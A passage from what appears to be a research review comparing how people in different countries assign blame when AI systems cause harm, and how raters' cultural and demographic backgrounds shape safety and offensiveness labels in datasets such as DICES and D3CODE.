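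Chinese participants blamed Robin 5.3 points more for using the personalised model than the standard one. This difference was no longer reliable once the researchers controlled for experience with chatbots and attitudes to technology. In the other three countries, the choice of model made no reliable difference to blame.

The samples may also be less alike than they appear. Checks on comprehension of the story removed 150 of the 640 British recruits but 38 of the 667 Chinese recruits. The answers date from July to September 2023, when many participants had little experience of chatbots, so attitudes may have changed since.

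### Driverless cars in China and South Korea

Unlike Robin, who could have read the post more carefully before publishing it, a passenger in a driverless car has no chance to intervene. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, ran seven experiments with 2,668 people about a car that injures a pedestrian. They compared three riders who were not driving: the owner of a private driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi.

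Participants held both the owner of a driverless car and the passenger of a driverless taxi more responsible than the passenger of an ordinary taxi. This held in China and South Korea, whether participants imagined themselves in that position or judged someone else, and whether or not anyone was in the car at the time. Ownership cannot fully explain the difference, because the driverless-taxi passenger did not own the car.

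Participants expected these occupants to foresee what might happen when they used a driverless car, but did not think they had more control over the driving. Foresight alone is not enough for blame in the path model, so perhaps participants also thought the occupants could have prevented the injury by not using the car, although that would be a very broad idea of prevention.

Both countries are in East Asia, so their agreement provides little evidence about a divide between East and West. It does show that people outside the Western countries where most such research takes place can hold a user responsible for a machine's accident.

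### Advice to drone operators in India and the OECD

In *From OECD to India* (Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues, 2023), participants judged decisions they had made themselves. The team recruited 302 people in India and 351 in countries of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states. About three-quarters of the OECD answers came from Europe and most of the rest from North America.

Participants played the operator of a drone system on missions to rescue people or defend against terrorists. They had 30 seconds to choose among three options, weighing the number of lives at stake against the chance of success. An AI or a human expert either advised them or made a decision they could overrule. After each mission, they rated how responsible various parties were for the outcome on a scale of 1 to 7. The averages below come from the researchers' statistical model, before adjustment for age, sex or other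 characteristics.

| Party | OECD | India |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 5.95 | 5.85 |
| Human expert | 4.30 | 5.10 |
| AI expert | 2.60 | 4.49 |
| Programmer of the AI | 3.56 | 4.87 |
| Seller of the AI | 3.62 | 4.72 |

Indian participants rated the AI almost two points higher than OECD participants did, and its programmer and seller over a point higher. In their summary, Agrawal and colleagues describe the Indian ratings of the human and AI experts as equal, but in their model the human's rating is 0.61 points higher. The gap in the OECD sample was 1.70 points.

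The researchers tentatively link the result to collectivism. They suggest that OECD participants took most of the responsibility themselves because they acted last, while Indian participants spread it among everyone who had influenced the outcome, perhaps even the AI.

But if Indian participants were sharing out responsibility, they should have held themselves less responsible than OECD participants did. Instead, they held themselves equally responsible and blamed others more. They may simply have preferred higher numbers. The similar self-ratings are some evidence against this, but they were already near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference to appear.

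The two samples were also very different. The Indian participants were about ten years older on average, fewer were women (24%, compared with 58% of the OECD group), and more had studied mathematics (81%, compared with 36%). Adjusting for these and other characteristics left most of the gaps in place (1.67 points for the AI, 1.34 for the programmer and 0.86 for the seller). But the OECD participants were recruited through Prolific and the Indian participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, so no adjustment could separate the effect of the platform from that of the country.

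### How much the country matters

The table gives a rough comparison of how much of the variation in ratings country and scenario each accounted for in the three studies that allow it. The figures for the mine are calculated from the published test statistics, and the studies differ in design, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

| Rating | What changed in the scenario | Scenario | Country |
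|---|---|---|---|
| Blame in the mine (Komatsu and colleagues) | Whether the agent opened the chute | 13% | 2% |
| Pilot's responsibility (Kneer and Christen) | Human or AI pilot | 16% | 5% |
| General's responsibility (Kneer and Christen) | Human or AI pilot | 8% | 3% |
| Expert's responsibility (Agrawal and colleagues) | Human or AI expert | 10% | 14% |

In the mine and bombing stories, what happened mattered several times more for blame than where the reader lived. This depends partly on which change to the story we choose, since swapping the repairman for a robot explained only about 0.5% of the variation in blame, less than country did. The drone study is the exception, and its samples were the most poorly matched.

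The overall effect of country can also be misleading, because it includes any tendency to blame everyone more. Countries treat machines differently if the gap in blame between humans and machines varies by country. That gap did not vary reliably in the mine or bombing cases. It did in the drone study, but these differences in the gap accounted for only 2.5% of the variation.

Differences between scenarios may also explain seemingly conflicting results. Americans and Germans held the AI pilot fairly responsible, while OECD participants rated the AI expert's responsibility at only 2.6 out of 7. Agrawal and colleagues note that their participants could overrule the AI expert. The AI pilot, EMEX2, by contrast, made its own decision to drop the bomb.

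Recent studies of related attitudes are just as mixed. In *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*, Rahman, Babiker and colleagues surveyed 323 Arabs in the Gulf states and 316 people in Britain about four uses of AI that varied in how automated and how critical they were. In both samples, people who saw more risk had stronger ethical concerns, and the researchers call the cultural variation modest. The survey asked about risks, benefits and ethical concerns rather than blame, so it shows how worried people are about each use of AI before anything has gone wrong.

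Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, found a clearer difference. They had 600 people in Japan play economic games for small sums against a human or an AI, and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study. In one game, a player whose partner had trusted them could choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the partner with nothing. Across the games, Americans cooperated less with the AI than with humans, while people in Japan cooperated equally with both. Americans felt bad about exploiting a human but not an AI, while people in Japan felt much the same about exploiting either.

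These games concern how people treat a machine rather than how they judge one that has done harm. Someone may feel guilty about cheating an AI without thinking it deserves blame for an accident. The result does show that cultures can differ strongly in their feelings towards machines and still have similar patterns of blame.

### The answers on offer

None of the five experiments on blame and responsibility is a good test of whether the contrast between person, situation and group reappears for machines. Participants mainly rated particular parties, not the relative importance of character and circumstances. It is also unclear how to classify their answers, because an AI could be either the agent whose faults explain the harm or part of the circumstances in which a person acted. In the blog story, observers who were more sensitive to circumstances might have excused Robin for relying on a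 chatbot. Chinese participants did not reliably do so, but Robin chose to use the chatbot, so it would be a weak excuse in any country.

The studies' choice of parties is a bigger obstacle. Komatsu and colleagues asked only about the repairman or the robot, and Earp and colleagues asked only about Robin. Zhai and colleagues compared the people in the cars. Kneer and Christen included a commander but no organisation. Agrawal and colleagues came closest to including a company by asking about the AI's seller, but participants might have pictured either a firm or a salesperson.

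In the mining experiments, some participants wrote that the robot's designers deserved the blame, an answer the slider did not allow. The researchers counted them among those who refused to judge the robot morally, and excluded this whole group from the comparison of blame. That makes sense for studying blame directed at robots, but it removed the participants who blamed the people who made the robot. Americans were more likely to be excluded. We can't tell whether this contradicts the idea that Japanese people look more readily to organisations, because the excluded group also included people who thought that a robot was just a machine.

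A better test would present the same accident in each country and ask separately how much participants blame the AI, its user, an individual programmer, the company and its chief executive. In some versions, the chief executive could have joined after the accident, like the school principal in Zemba and colleagues' research. If that pattern extends to AI, Japanese participants should blame the new executive more than Americans do, even when both groups blame the AI equally.

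Single-country studies have begun to examine how the answer options people are given affect blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that when an AI had little agency, people blamed the human more than the AI, by a similar margin whether or not the story included a developer. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault before and after the AI is removed as an option. Similar comparisons across countries would show whether removing an option affects people more in some countries than in others.

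Anyone collecting responsibility labels must also decide which answers to offer. If a form about PocketOS listed only the coding agent and its user, a rater who blamed Railway would have to pick one of those two or leave the question blank. The data would then not show any tendency in the rater's country to hold companies responsible.

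## American and Indian raters judging chatbot safety

People usually ask who is responsible for an AI failure only after someone has decided it was a failure. For a chatbot's replies, a handful of raters often make that decision. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provided an early large test of how much the decision depends on who the raters are. Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per conversation, too few to compare groups of raters. DICES, short for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety, contains at least 60 per conversation, from people in the United States and India who could also report their gender, age and ethnicity.

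### The conversations and the questions

The conversations came from red-teaming. Each had at most five turns, and raters judged only the chatbot's last reply. Some attempts to provoke the chatbot failed. In one exchange, which *SimBench* (2025) reproduces, the chatbot asked whether the user was going to be okay and ended with "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though."

The dataset has two parts, named after the number of conversations in each.

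| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters recruited | 173 (93 in India, 80 in the US) | 123 (all in the US) |
| Raters removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 104 after removals |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe". In DICES-350, just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". No question covered blame, so the dataset can show disagreement about harm but not about responsibility.

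Google's safety experts also labelled all 350 conversations in the second part. Their labels differed from the raters' majority verdict in 34% of conversations, even though all the raters lived in the same country. In 30% of all conversations the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened. These experts also write guidelines for raters, so they may have applied company policy more strictly than people who were new to it.

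### Disagreement within each country

*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) measured how much each pair of raters differed on the other 990 conversations. Americans agreed with one another more than Indians did. The average difference was 0.030 for Americans and 0.064 for Indians, which implies that two Americans typically gave different answers to about one of the 24 questions on a conversation, while two Indians differed on slightly more than two.

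Recruitment accounts for some of this gap. The raters came from two platforms, and the least consistent group by far was Indian men from the smaller one, which supplied only 12 Indian raters in total. A few careless or unusual people could have raised the Indian average considerably. But the gap remained among raters from the larger platform (0.018 for Americans and 0.045 for Indians), so those few men cannot explain all of it.

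The Indian raters disagreed among themselves more than the American raters did, but the analysis did not report which group called more replies unsafe. A developer who switched from American to Indian raters should therefore expect more split votes, but could not predict from this result whether they would rate the chatbot as more or less safe.

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) later reanalysed DICES-990 with seven other datasets, including the 21-country study of offensive comments. They used the World Values Survey to group countries into cultural zones. In DICES-990, knowing whether a rater belonged to the American or the Indian zone improved predictions of their ratings. Averaged across the datasets, though, zones accounted for only about 5% of the variation between raters, about the same as age, gender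 and ethnicity together.

A small average effect can still matter for particular items. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that raters chosen without regard to culture would label about 10% of items safe when people from at least one cultural background would judge them unsafe. Most conversations may get the same label from any group of raters, while the labels for a minority depend heavily on who the raters are.

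### Combinations of ethnicity, gender and age

DICES-350 allows a closer comparison of American raters. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) divided each group's agreement among its own members by its agreement with everyone else. A result of 1 means belonging to the group makes no difference. Neither age nor gender alone produced a reliable result, and among the ethnic groups only Latine raters stood out (1.14). Differences were larger when the researchers combined ethnicity with gender. White men scored 1.26 and Latine women 1.20, while White women scored 0.75 and Asian women 0.54.

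White men agreed with one another largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often among all raters. But DICES-350 included only nine White men and nine Asian women. Of these ratios, only the one for White men remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing many groups.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both parts of the dataset together, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. Their multilevel model estimated how readily each rater objects in general and how many objections each conversation tends to attract, so they could test whether raters' backgrounds predicted their verdicts after accounting for those differences.

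Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to give a verdict other than "safe". East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to say "unsafe". A project that balances ethnicity and gender separately could miss this, because half its raters could be women and a quarter South Asian without any being South Asian women.

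The result for South Asian women may partly reflect nationality. Homan and colleagues' models included ethnicity, gender, age and education but no separate term for country, and many of the South Asian raters probably lived in India. The model that combined traits also predicted verdicts only slightly better than one that treated each trait separately.

The severity of a conversation affected some groups' ratings more than others'. Experts had graded about half of the conversations from "benign" to "extreme". The estimated chance that an Indigenous woman would rate a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while for White women it rose by 11 percentage points. But only ten raters identified as Indigenous, and that category included people as different as Native Hawaiians and Indigenous Mexicans.

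The evidence on age is harder to interpret. Homan and colleagues conclude that younger raters called more conversations unsafe, although they report the opposite in one passage of their results. Prabhakaran and colleagues found no reliable effect of age, but they measured how much raters within each generation agreed with one another, not how strict they were, so their finding does not rule out generational differences in strictness.

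These patterns also may not hold for other material. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes an image that a model generated from the request "stubbed toe nothing gory". East Asian women, the more lenient group in DICES, most often gave it the worst score on a scale of 0 to 4, while White men most often gave it a 2. Only 35 people scored the image, so each group's result is based on very few people.

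Across many images, the average differences between groups are modest. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports a 0.55 probability that a woman would give a higher harm score than a man, and a 0.57 probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a White rater. A probability of 0.5 would mean no difference between the groups. Guessing an individual's verdict from gender or race would often give the wrong answer.

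### How a majority vote hides disagreement

A modest change in the pool of raters can reverse a label. Suppose 20% of people in group A and 80% of people in group B would call a chatbot's reply unsafe, and a project hires ten raters to label the reply by majority vote.

| Rater pool | Expected share saying "unsafe" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 7 from A, 3 from B | (7 × 20% + 3 × 80%) ÷ 10 = 38% | Safe |
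| 3 from A, 7 from B | (3 × 20% + 7 × 80%) ÷ 10 = 62% | Unsafe |

The label depends on which raters are recruited, even when the reply and each rater's opinion of it stay the same. A label of "safe" also doesn't show that nearly four in ten raters objected, including most of group B.

These are expected shares, and actual votes would vary by chance. If the project drew seven raters from A and three from B at random, a majority would still say "unsafe" about 9% of the time, and the vote would tie about 19% of the time.

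Publishing the share of votes along with the label would help, but it would not show how the groups differed. A reply that 38% of each group objected to would have the same figure. A developer might want to treat the two replies differently, because the first is a serious problem for one group and the second is mildly controversial in both. To tell them apart, the developer needs each group's votes.

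In a real conversation reported by Homan and colleagues, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, including 70% of the Black raters and 36% of the White raters. At those rates, the majority of a panel of three Black raters would label it unsafe about 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for three White raters. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably wider than usual.

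However, the 40 raters in the second round of ratings split almost evenly between "safe" and "unsafe" on about a quarter of the 990 conversations. With only three to five raters, the label for such a conversation would be nearly random, and a unanimous vote could hide the split.

### Ableist comments in India and the United States

DICES records raters' decisions but little about their reasons. Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, asked for reasons as well. They recruited 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India to judge social media comments for ableism, which is prejudice against disabled people. Of the 100 comments in English, 85 had been labelled ableist and 15 not ableist in an earlier dataset that disabled people helped build. Four American and four Indian language models rated the same comments. The table gives the average ableism ratings on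 a scale from 0 to 10.

| Who gave the rating | Ableist comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people in the US | 6.47 | 1.12 |
| Disabled people in India | 6.97 | 2.43 |
| American models | 8.56 | 1.09 |
| Indian models | 6.10 | 1.88 |

Indian participants gave higher ratings than Americans overall, but ratings of individual messages differed widely in both directions. The question "Are you sure your partner loves you?" scored 8.13 in India and 0.67 in the United States. Americans thought it was rude but could apply to anyone, while Indians wrote about the fear that a partner stays out of pity. The comment "It's amazing how positive you are!" scored 1.63 in India and 5.28 in the United States, where participants found such praise condescending.

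Indian participants often defended remarks like this by pointing to the speaker's intention. One described a commenter as "trying to be compassionate". Americans put more weight on what the remark implied about disabled people, whether or not the speaker meant well. This is some of the most direct evidence connecting research on blame with research on annotation, because the raters themselves mentioned intention when explaining their harm labels. It is further evidence against the simple view that Westerners judge intentions and Asians judge outcomes.

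The evidence is still thin. Each comment received only three to five ratings from each group, so one unusual participant could considerably change a comment's average rating. Participants explained only some of their ratings, and may have thought of the speaker's intention afterwards to justify a first impression.

The relationship that participants assumed between the speaker and the listener also affected their ratings. Hindi has formal and casual ways of addressing someone, and the researchers translated every comment into both. Indian participants tended to take the formal version of "Why don't you get better glasses?" as coming from an intrusive stranger and the casual version as coming from a friend. On average, they rated the casual comments slightly less toxic, whereas several of the models rated them more toxic.

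The American models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and have long since been surpassed, tended to rate ableist comments more severely than people in either country did. Their explanations, though, were more like the American participants' than the Indian participants'. They often described kind but condescending remarks as "inspiration porn", an idea largely missing from the Indian explanations. On average, the Indian models rated the comments less severely than the Indian participants did, so building a model in India did not make it judge as disabled people there do.

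### Several questions under one label

Raters who choose the same label may also have answered different questions. Wang and colleagues read the 5,372 comments that raters left on AI-generated images. Raters were told to focus on the image, but some judged the prompt behind it. One wrote that the image wasn't harmful "but the prompt definitely is". Some treated a distorted face as disturbing or as a sign of pain, while another dismissed a similar distortion as a harmless flaw. Two raters could therefore agree about everything in a picture and still label it differently.

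In their comments, raters also described reactions they had not been asked about. They mentioned fear 233 times, and a substantial share of those mentions concerned images they had labelled as not harmful. Some people consider fright itself a harm, while others consider a frightening picture harmful only if it might hurt someone.

The question asked can change the apparent gap between groups. When Wang and colleagues asked about harm to others rather than to the raters themselves, scores rose more in some groups than in others. The table shows the average answers on a scale from 0 to 4.

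| Raters | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

Black raters scored 0.39 points higher than White raters on the first question, but only 0.19 points higher on the second, which asked about other people. The gap between women and men shrank from 0.21 to 0.08. Researchers who asked only the second question would have concluded that background mattered much less. White raters and men may have adjusted their answers because they expected others to be more sensitive than they were.

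Wang and colleagues also tested whether women gave higher scores because many of the images sexualised women. Removing 350 sexual or gender-related images barely changed the difference between men and women in how far the two scores diverged, so women's reactions to pictures of women cannot explain the pattern.

### Carelessness and sincere disagreement

Raters sometimes disagree only because one of them got bored, misread the instructions or clicked the wrong button. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls this "noise" and reserves "signal" for disagreement that comes from raters' beliefs and experiences. If most of the disagreement in DICES were noise, a majority vote would be a sensible way to remove it.

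DICES is vulnerable to noise because a single "yes" marks a conversation as unsafe. If a rater considers a conversation entirely safe but accidentally clicks "yes" on 1% of questions, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, with 16 questions and about 21% with 24. A group of slightly careless raters could therefore look noticeably more worried about safety than a careful group with the same opinions.

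Nineteen people rated conversations in both rounds of DICES-990, four months apart. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. The average rater answered roughly 10,000 questions in each round, so ten reversals are not alarming. Thousands of reversals suggest inattention or a changed understanding of the task, though people can also sincerely change their minds.

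To detect careless work in DICES-350, the researchers checked for raters who gave every conversation the same label or who often finished in a fraction of the usual two minutes. Homan and colleagues also flagged people who disagreed with other raters unusually often, then inspected their answers by hand before excluding anyone. Flagging people for disagreement is risky in a study of disagreement, because if the few members of a minority see a danger that others miss, the check will flag them along with the careless raters.

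Control items avoid this problem. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) gave each rater five harmless requests, each paired with a harmless image, such as a photo of an Irish dog. Someone who repeatedly finds violence in such pictures is probably not paying attention, whatever their culture. The team also read flagged raters' comments before deciding whether to discard their data, and marked 20 raters as low quality. Control items can catch people who click at random, but not those who mark everything as safe.

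Prabhakaran and colleagues tested whether the remaining disagreement was related to raters' backgrounds. They shuffled the demographic details among the raters many times, leaving the ratings unchanged, and measured agreement within the resulting groups. If background were unrelated to the ratings, agreement in the real groups should be similar to agreement in the shuffled ones. In some groups it was not, which is good evidence that the disagreement is not purely random. But carelessness can also differ between groups, for example if a recruitment platform attracts hurried workers in one country. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot fully separate good disagreement from bad.

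*NUTMEG* (2025) offers a statistical method for this problem. Older methods estimate each rater's reliability by how often they match the consensus, which penalises raters from groups with different views. *NUTMEG* instead accounts for each rater's group, so it can preserve a group's consistent disagreement with the majority while giving scattered errors less weight. Someone must choose the groups in advance, and the results for South Asian and East Asian women suggest that obvious choices, such as "Asian" or "women", could combine people who disagree.

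Training does not remove sincere disagreement either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found that experts judging the safety of mental health chatbots disagreed because they used different professional frameworks. Averaging their scores would produce a compromise that perhaps none of them would defend.

Most annotation studies don't report enough for readers to investigate any of this. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers often left out the raters' backgrounds and training, how much the raters agreed, and how the researchers settled disagreements.

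## Offensive comments rated in 21 countries

The DICES dataset has raters in only two countries and no data on their values. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of online comments in 21 countries and also asked the raters about their moral concerns. Their dataset is relevant to a dispute about which raters a project should recruit. Some researchers treat country as a useful guide to how people judge harm, while others think a person's values and experiences explain more.

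### Forty comments each

The team recruited 4,309 people in eight regions, balanced by gender and age, to rate 4,554 English comments. The comments came from the Jigsaw dataset, which researchers often use to train filters for toxic language. The team picked some at random, some for their moral content and some because they mentioned social groups. The last two kinds probably divide people more than everyday posts do, so raters might disagree less about a typical comment.

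Each participant rated 40 comments on a scale from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive). At least three people from every region rated each comment. Half the participants received a definition of extreme offensiveness, so their task was closer to applying a rule. The other half used their own definition, which is closer to giving a personal view. Saakyan and colleagues pooled the two halves when they later reanalysed the data. Pooling should not create differences between countries if each country had a similar mix of the two tasks, but it may increase disagreement within countries.

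Participants also completed a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which holds that people share a few basic moral concerns but weigh them differently. This version measured six concerns: care (protecting vulnerable people from harm), equality (treating everyone the same), proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity (avoiding what seems degrading or contaminating).

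### Comments that raters did not understand

Participants could also answer "I do not understand this message". Davani and colleagues store this answer as −1 in the raw ratings column of the published files. A second column reduces each rating to offensive (2 or more) or not offensive (0 or 1) and leaves these answers blank. Averaging the raw column without removing the −1s would count these answers as less offensive than "not offensive at all".

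Removing "I do not understand" answers can distort the results. If 4,309 people each rated 40 comments, they gave 172,360 answers. Saakyan and colleagues' analysis includes about 153,300, which is 11% fewer. These removals probably account for part of the difference, though other exclusions may have contributed.

Suppose ten people in one region rate a comment full of American slang. Four do not understand it, four find it offensive and two find it harmless. If a researcher discards the answers from the four who did not understand, 67% of the remaining raters consider the comment offensive. If those four would have found it harmless in translation, the true figure would be 40%, and a majority vote would label the comment harmless instead of offensive.

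Losing these ratings matters most when some groups choose this answer more often than others. The ratings that remain from those groups come disproportionately from people who read English easily. If those people also follow more American media, discarding the other ratings could make their region look more like the United States than it is. Raters who misread a comment without realising it could have the opposite effect, because their mistakes can look like a cultural difference.

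In a later analysis, *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) found that comment length was related to ratings differently among Egyptian participants, a possible sign of language difficulties. They do not attribute the difference to language, and longer comments may also give readers more to object to.

### Which comments divide the regions

A country's average strictness can be a poor guide to how its raters judge a particular comment. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that Japanese raters in D3CODE were less likely than others to call comments offensive. But one Japanese rater objected to a comment on a historically sensitive topic, although most raters considered the comment acceptable.

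Saakyan and colleagues looked for comments that only one group of countries would consider harmful. They sorted countries into four groups using two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise participation and tolerance. Of the 4,453 comments with enough ratings to compare, 485 (10.9%) were probably considered harmful by a majority in exactly one group.

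| Values in the rater's country | Comments that only this group considered harmful |
|---|---|
| Traditional, survival | 289 |
| Secular, self-expression | 126 |
| Traditional, self-expression | 58 |
| Secular, survival | 12 |

A project with no raters from traditional, survival-oriented countries would have missed the 289 comments in the first row. The counts depend partly on how many raters each group had, so they do not show that people in these countries are the most easily offended.

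A single comment may have only a few ratings. Saakyan and colleagues start by assuming that every rate of objection within a group is equally likely, then update on the ratings. If *k* of *n* raters object, their estimate of the rate is a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution, from which they calculate the probability that most of the group would object.

One comment asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries considered it harmful, while none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. The formula gives a 98.4% chance that most people in the first group would object, and a 0.2% chance for the second. The chance that most people would object in the first group but not in the second is therefore 0.984 × 0.998, or about 98%.

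Few comments divide raters this clearly. If only two of three raters in a group object, the formula gives a 69% chance that most of the group would. The researchers required a probability of only 50% to count a comment as culturally sensitive, so such a comment qualifies if the other groups clearly accept it. When they required 70%, the share of sensitive items across their datasets fell from about 10% to about 3%.

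Even a clean split between groups can arise by chance. If five of 13 raters object to a comment for reasons unrelated to culture, the chance that they are the five from one particular group is 1 in 1,287, so a few such splits would be unsurprising among thousands of comments. A cultural difference is plausible for the comment about the Church because it concerns reverence for a religious institution, but a developer would need more raters to confirm it.

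### Country or values

If values matter more than place, raters with similar values in different countries should agree more than raters from the same region whose values differ. To test this, Davani and colleagues grouped the raters into six clusters by moral concerns and compared agreement within clusters with agreement within regions. They conclude that the regions differ substantially and that individual moral values shape those differences.

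In a companion analysis, the team found that moral concerns, particularly care and purity, helped to account for cultural differences in what people considered offensive. Country could still matter, because growing up in a country may shape what a person cares about, which may then shape how they judge a comment. Values would then partly explain the national difference, and the two sides of the dispute would be describing different steps in the same process.

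Maurer and colleagues tested more strictly which traits matter by randomly dividing the D3CODE raters into two halves with a similar makeup and analysing each half separately. Their statistical model included the raters' traits, the language of the comments and combinations of the two, and shrank small or uncertain effects towards zero. Care was the only trait that predicted ratings by itself in both halves. About half of the effects they found, including combinations of traits, appeared in both.

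Some country-specific results did not replicate across the two halves of the participants. In the first half, the number of abusive words in a comment was related to ratings differently among Egyptians than among participants from other countries, but the second half did not clearly show this difference. A study with only the first half might have reported a national difference that would not have replicated in a similar group of Egyptians.

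The result for care is less surprising than it may seem, because saying that it is very important to protect people from emotional harm is close to saying that one dislikes insults. Both measures also come from the same person on the same occasion, so people who tend to choose high numbers would score high on both. Country and age group avoid this problem, which is one reason for researchers to keep recording them even if values predict ratings better.

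Raters' traits mattered more often in combination with a comment's wording than by themselves. For example, the results suggest that women may consider slurs related to prostitution more offensive than men do. This difference could disappear in an average across thousands of comments, because most contain no such slur.

Saakyan and colleagues make the best case for keeping culture as a unit of analysis. In D3CODE, adding a rater's cultural zone to a statistical model that already included age and gender improved its predictions. D3CODE was also the only one of their eight datasets in which the effects of age and gender clearly varied between zones. It was the largest of the eight and the only one to balance gender and age within each zone, so similar variation may have gone undetected in the others.

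Their zones are still very broad. "Latin America", for instance, includes both Guatemala and the Philippines. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as a culture oversimplifies it, but argue that measuring each rater's values is costly and hard to do at scale.

### Experience of online abuse

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of personal traits, but only among Americans. They had 100 people recruited through Prolific rate the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Examples given for the two ends of the scale were a question about the weather in Seattle and a request for instructions on trafficking children across borders. The researchers chose many borderline requests, so the set should produce more disagreement than ordinary chatbot use.

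Participants answered questions about ten demographic traits and took tests of values, moral concerns, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI. Those who had experienced more abuse online, or who used social media more often, gave higher harm ratings. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not by themselves reliably predict ratings. With only 100 participants, some of these groups must have been small, so the lack of a reliable effect is weak evidence that they judge alike.

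Race, sexual orientation and political affiliation were each related to how much weight people gave to harm to children, but the effects were small.

An earlier study, *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), found clearer demographic differences. Black participants rated the same comments as more offensive than other racial groups did, and people over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged people. Education made no significant difference. When Maurer and colleagues reanalysed the data, no demographic trait predicted ratings by itself.

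The reason may be statistical. Their version of the dataset has 13,036 ratings from only 262 raters, about 50 each. If a few older raters happen to be strict, their hundreds of ratings can look like strong evidence about older people in general. Maurer and colleagues' model, like Homan and colleagues' model of the DICES ratings, accounted for each rater's overall strictness, so it treated those ratings as evidence about a few individuals. This approach is safer, but with so few raters it could miss a real difference between groups.

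Questions about experience and attitudes may partly replace a longer demographic survey. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that a model given only raters' race, their opinion of toxic content online and their use of social media predicted ratings about as well as one given their full demographic information. The smaller model still used race, so this does not show that attitudes can replace demographics altogether.

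Attitudes can also be too similar to the judgment researchers want to explain. In another dataset of social media comments, Maurer and colleagues found that the most consistent predictors of toxicity ratings were whether a rater thought a comment should be removed and whether they were fine with seeing it. Someone who wants a comment removed will tend to call it toxic, so these predictors explain little about why people disagree.

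### How much background explains

Most estimates of how much raters' backgrounds influence their ratings are low, but they are hard to compare because each study calculates a share of a different quantity.

| Data and study | Explanation | Share explained | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE (Saakyan and colleagues) | Cultural zone | 5.2% | Differences in raters' overall strictness |
| D3CODE (Saakyan and colleagues) | Age and gender | 0.8% | Differences in raters' overall strictness |
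| D3CODE (Wang and colleagues) | Any one demographic trait, including country | At most 6.2% | Disagreement about the same comment |
| DICES (Wang and colleagues) | Any one demographic trait | At most 1.7% | Disagreement about the same conversation |
| PluriHarms (Li and colleagues) | Demographic and psychological traits | 2.3% | All variation in ratings |
| PluriHarms (Li and colleagues) | The same traits and their combinations | 6.9% | All variation in ratings |
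| PluriHarms (Li and colleagues) | Content of the request | 27.3% | All variation in ratings |

The PluriHarms figures include variation between questions, such as one about the weather and one about child trafficking, which no trait of the rater could explain. Rater traits therefore explain a larger share of the disagreement between people than 2.3% suggests. Saakyan and colleagues' figures measure only how strict or lenient a rater is overall. If people in one zone were harsher than average about religion and milder about everything else, their overall strictness might look average.

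Most disagreement remains after researchers account for raters' backgrounds, whichever measure they use. Wang and colleagues also compared how often pairs of raters agreed. Overall agreement ranged from 63% to 71% in the three datasets they examined, and it differed by at most 3.1 percentage points between pairs from the same demographic group and pairs from different groups.

Some of the unexplained variation in ratings reflects people's fairly consistent personal standards rather than carelessness. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a sample of ratings and asked it to predict an individual's ratings of new requests. Its predictions were off by about 25 points out of 100 when the sample showed average ratings, but by only about 20 points when it showed that individual's own ratings.

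### The ecological fallacy

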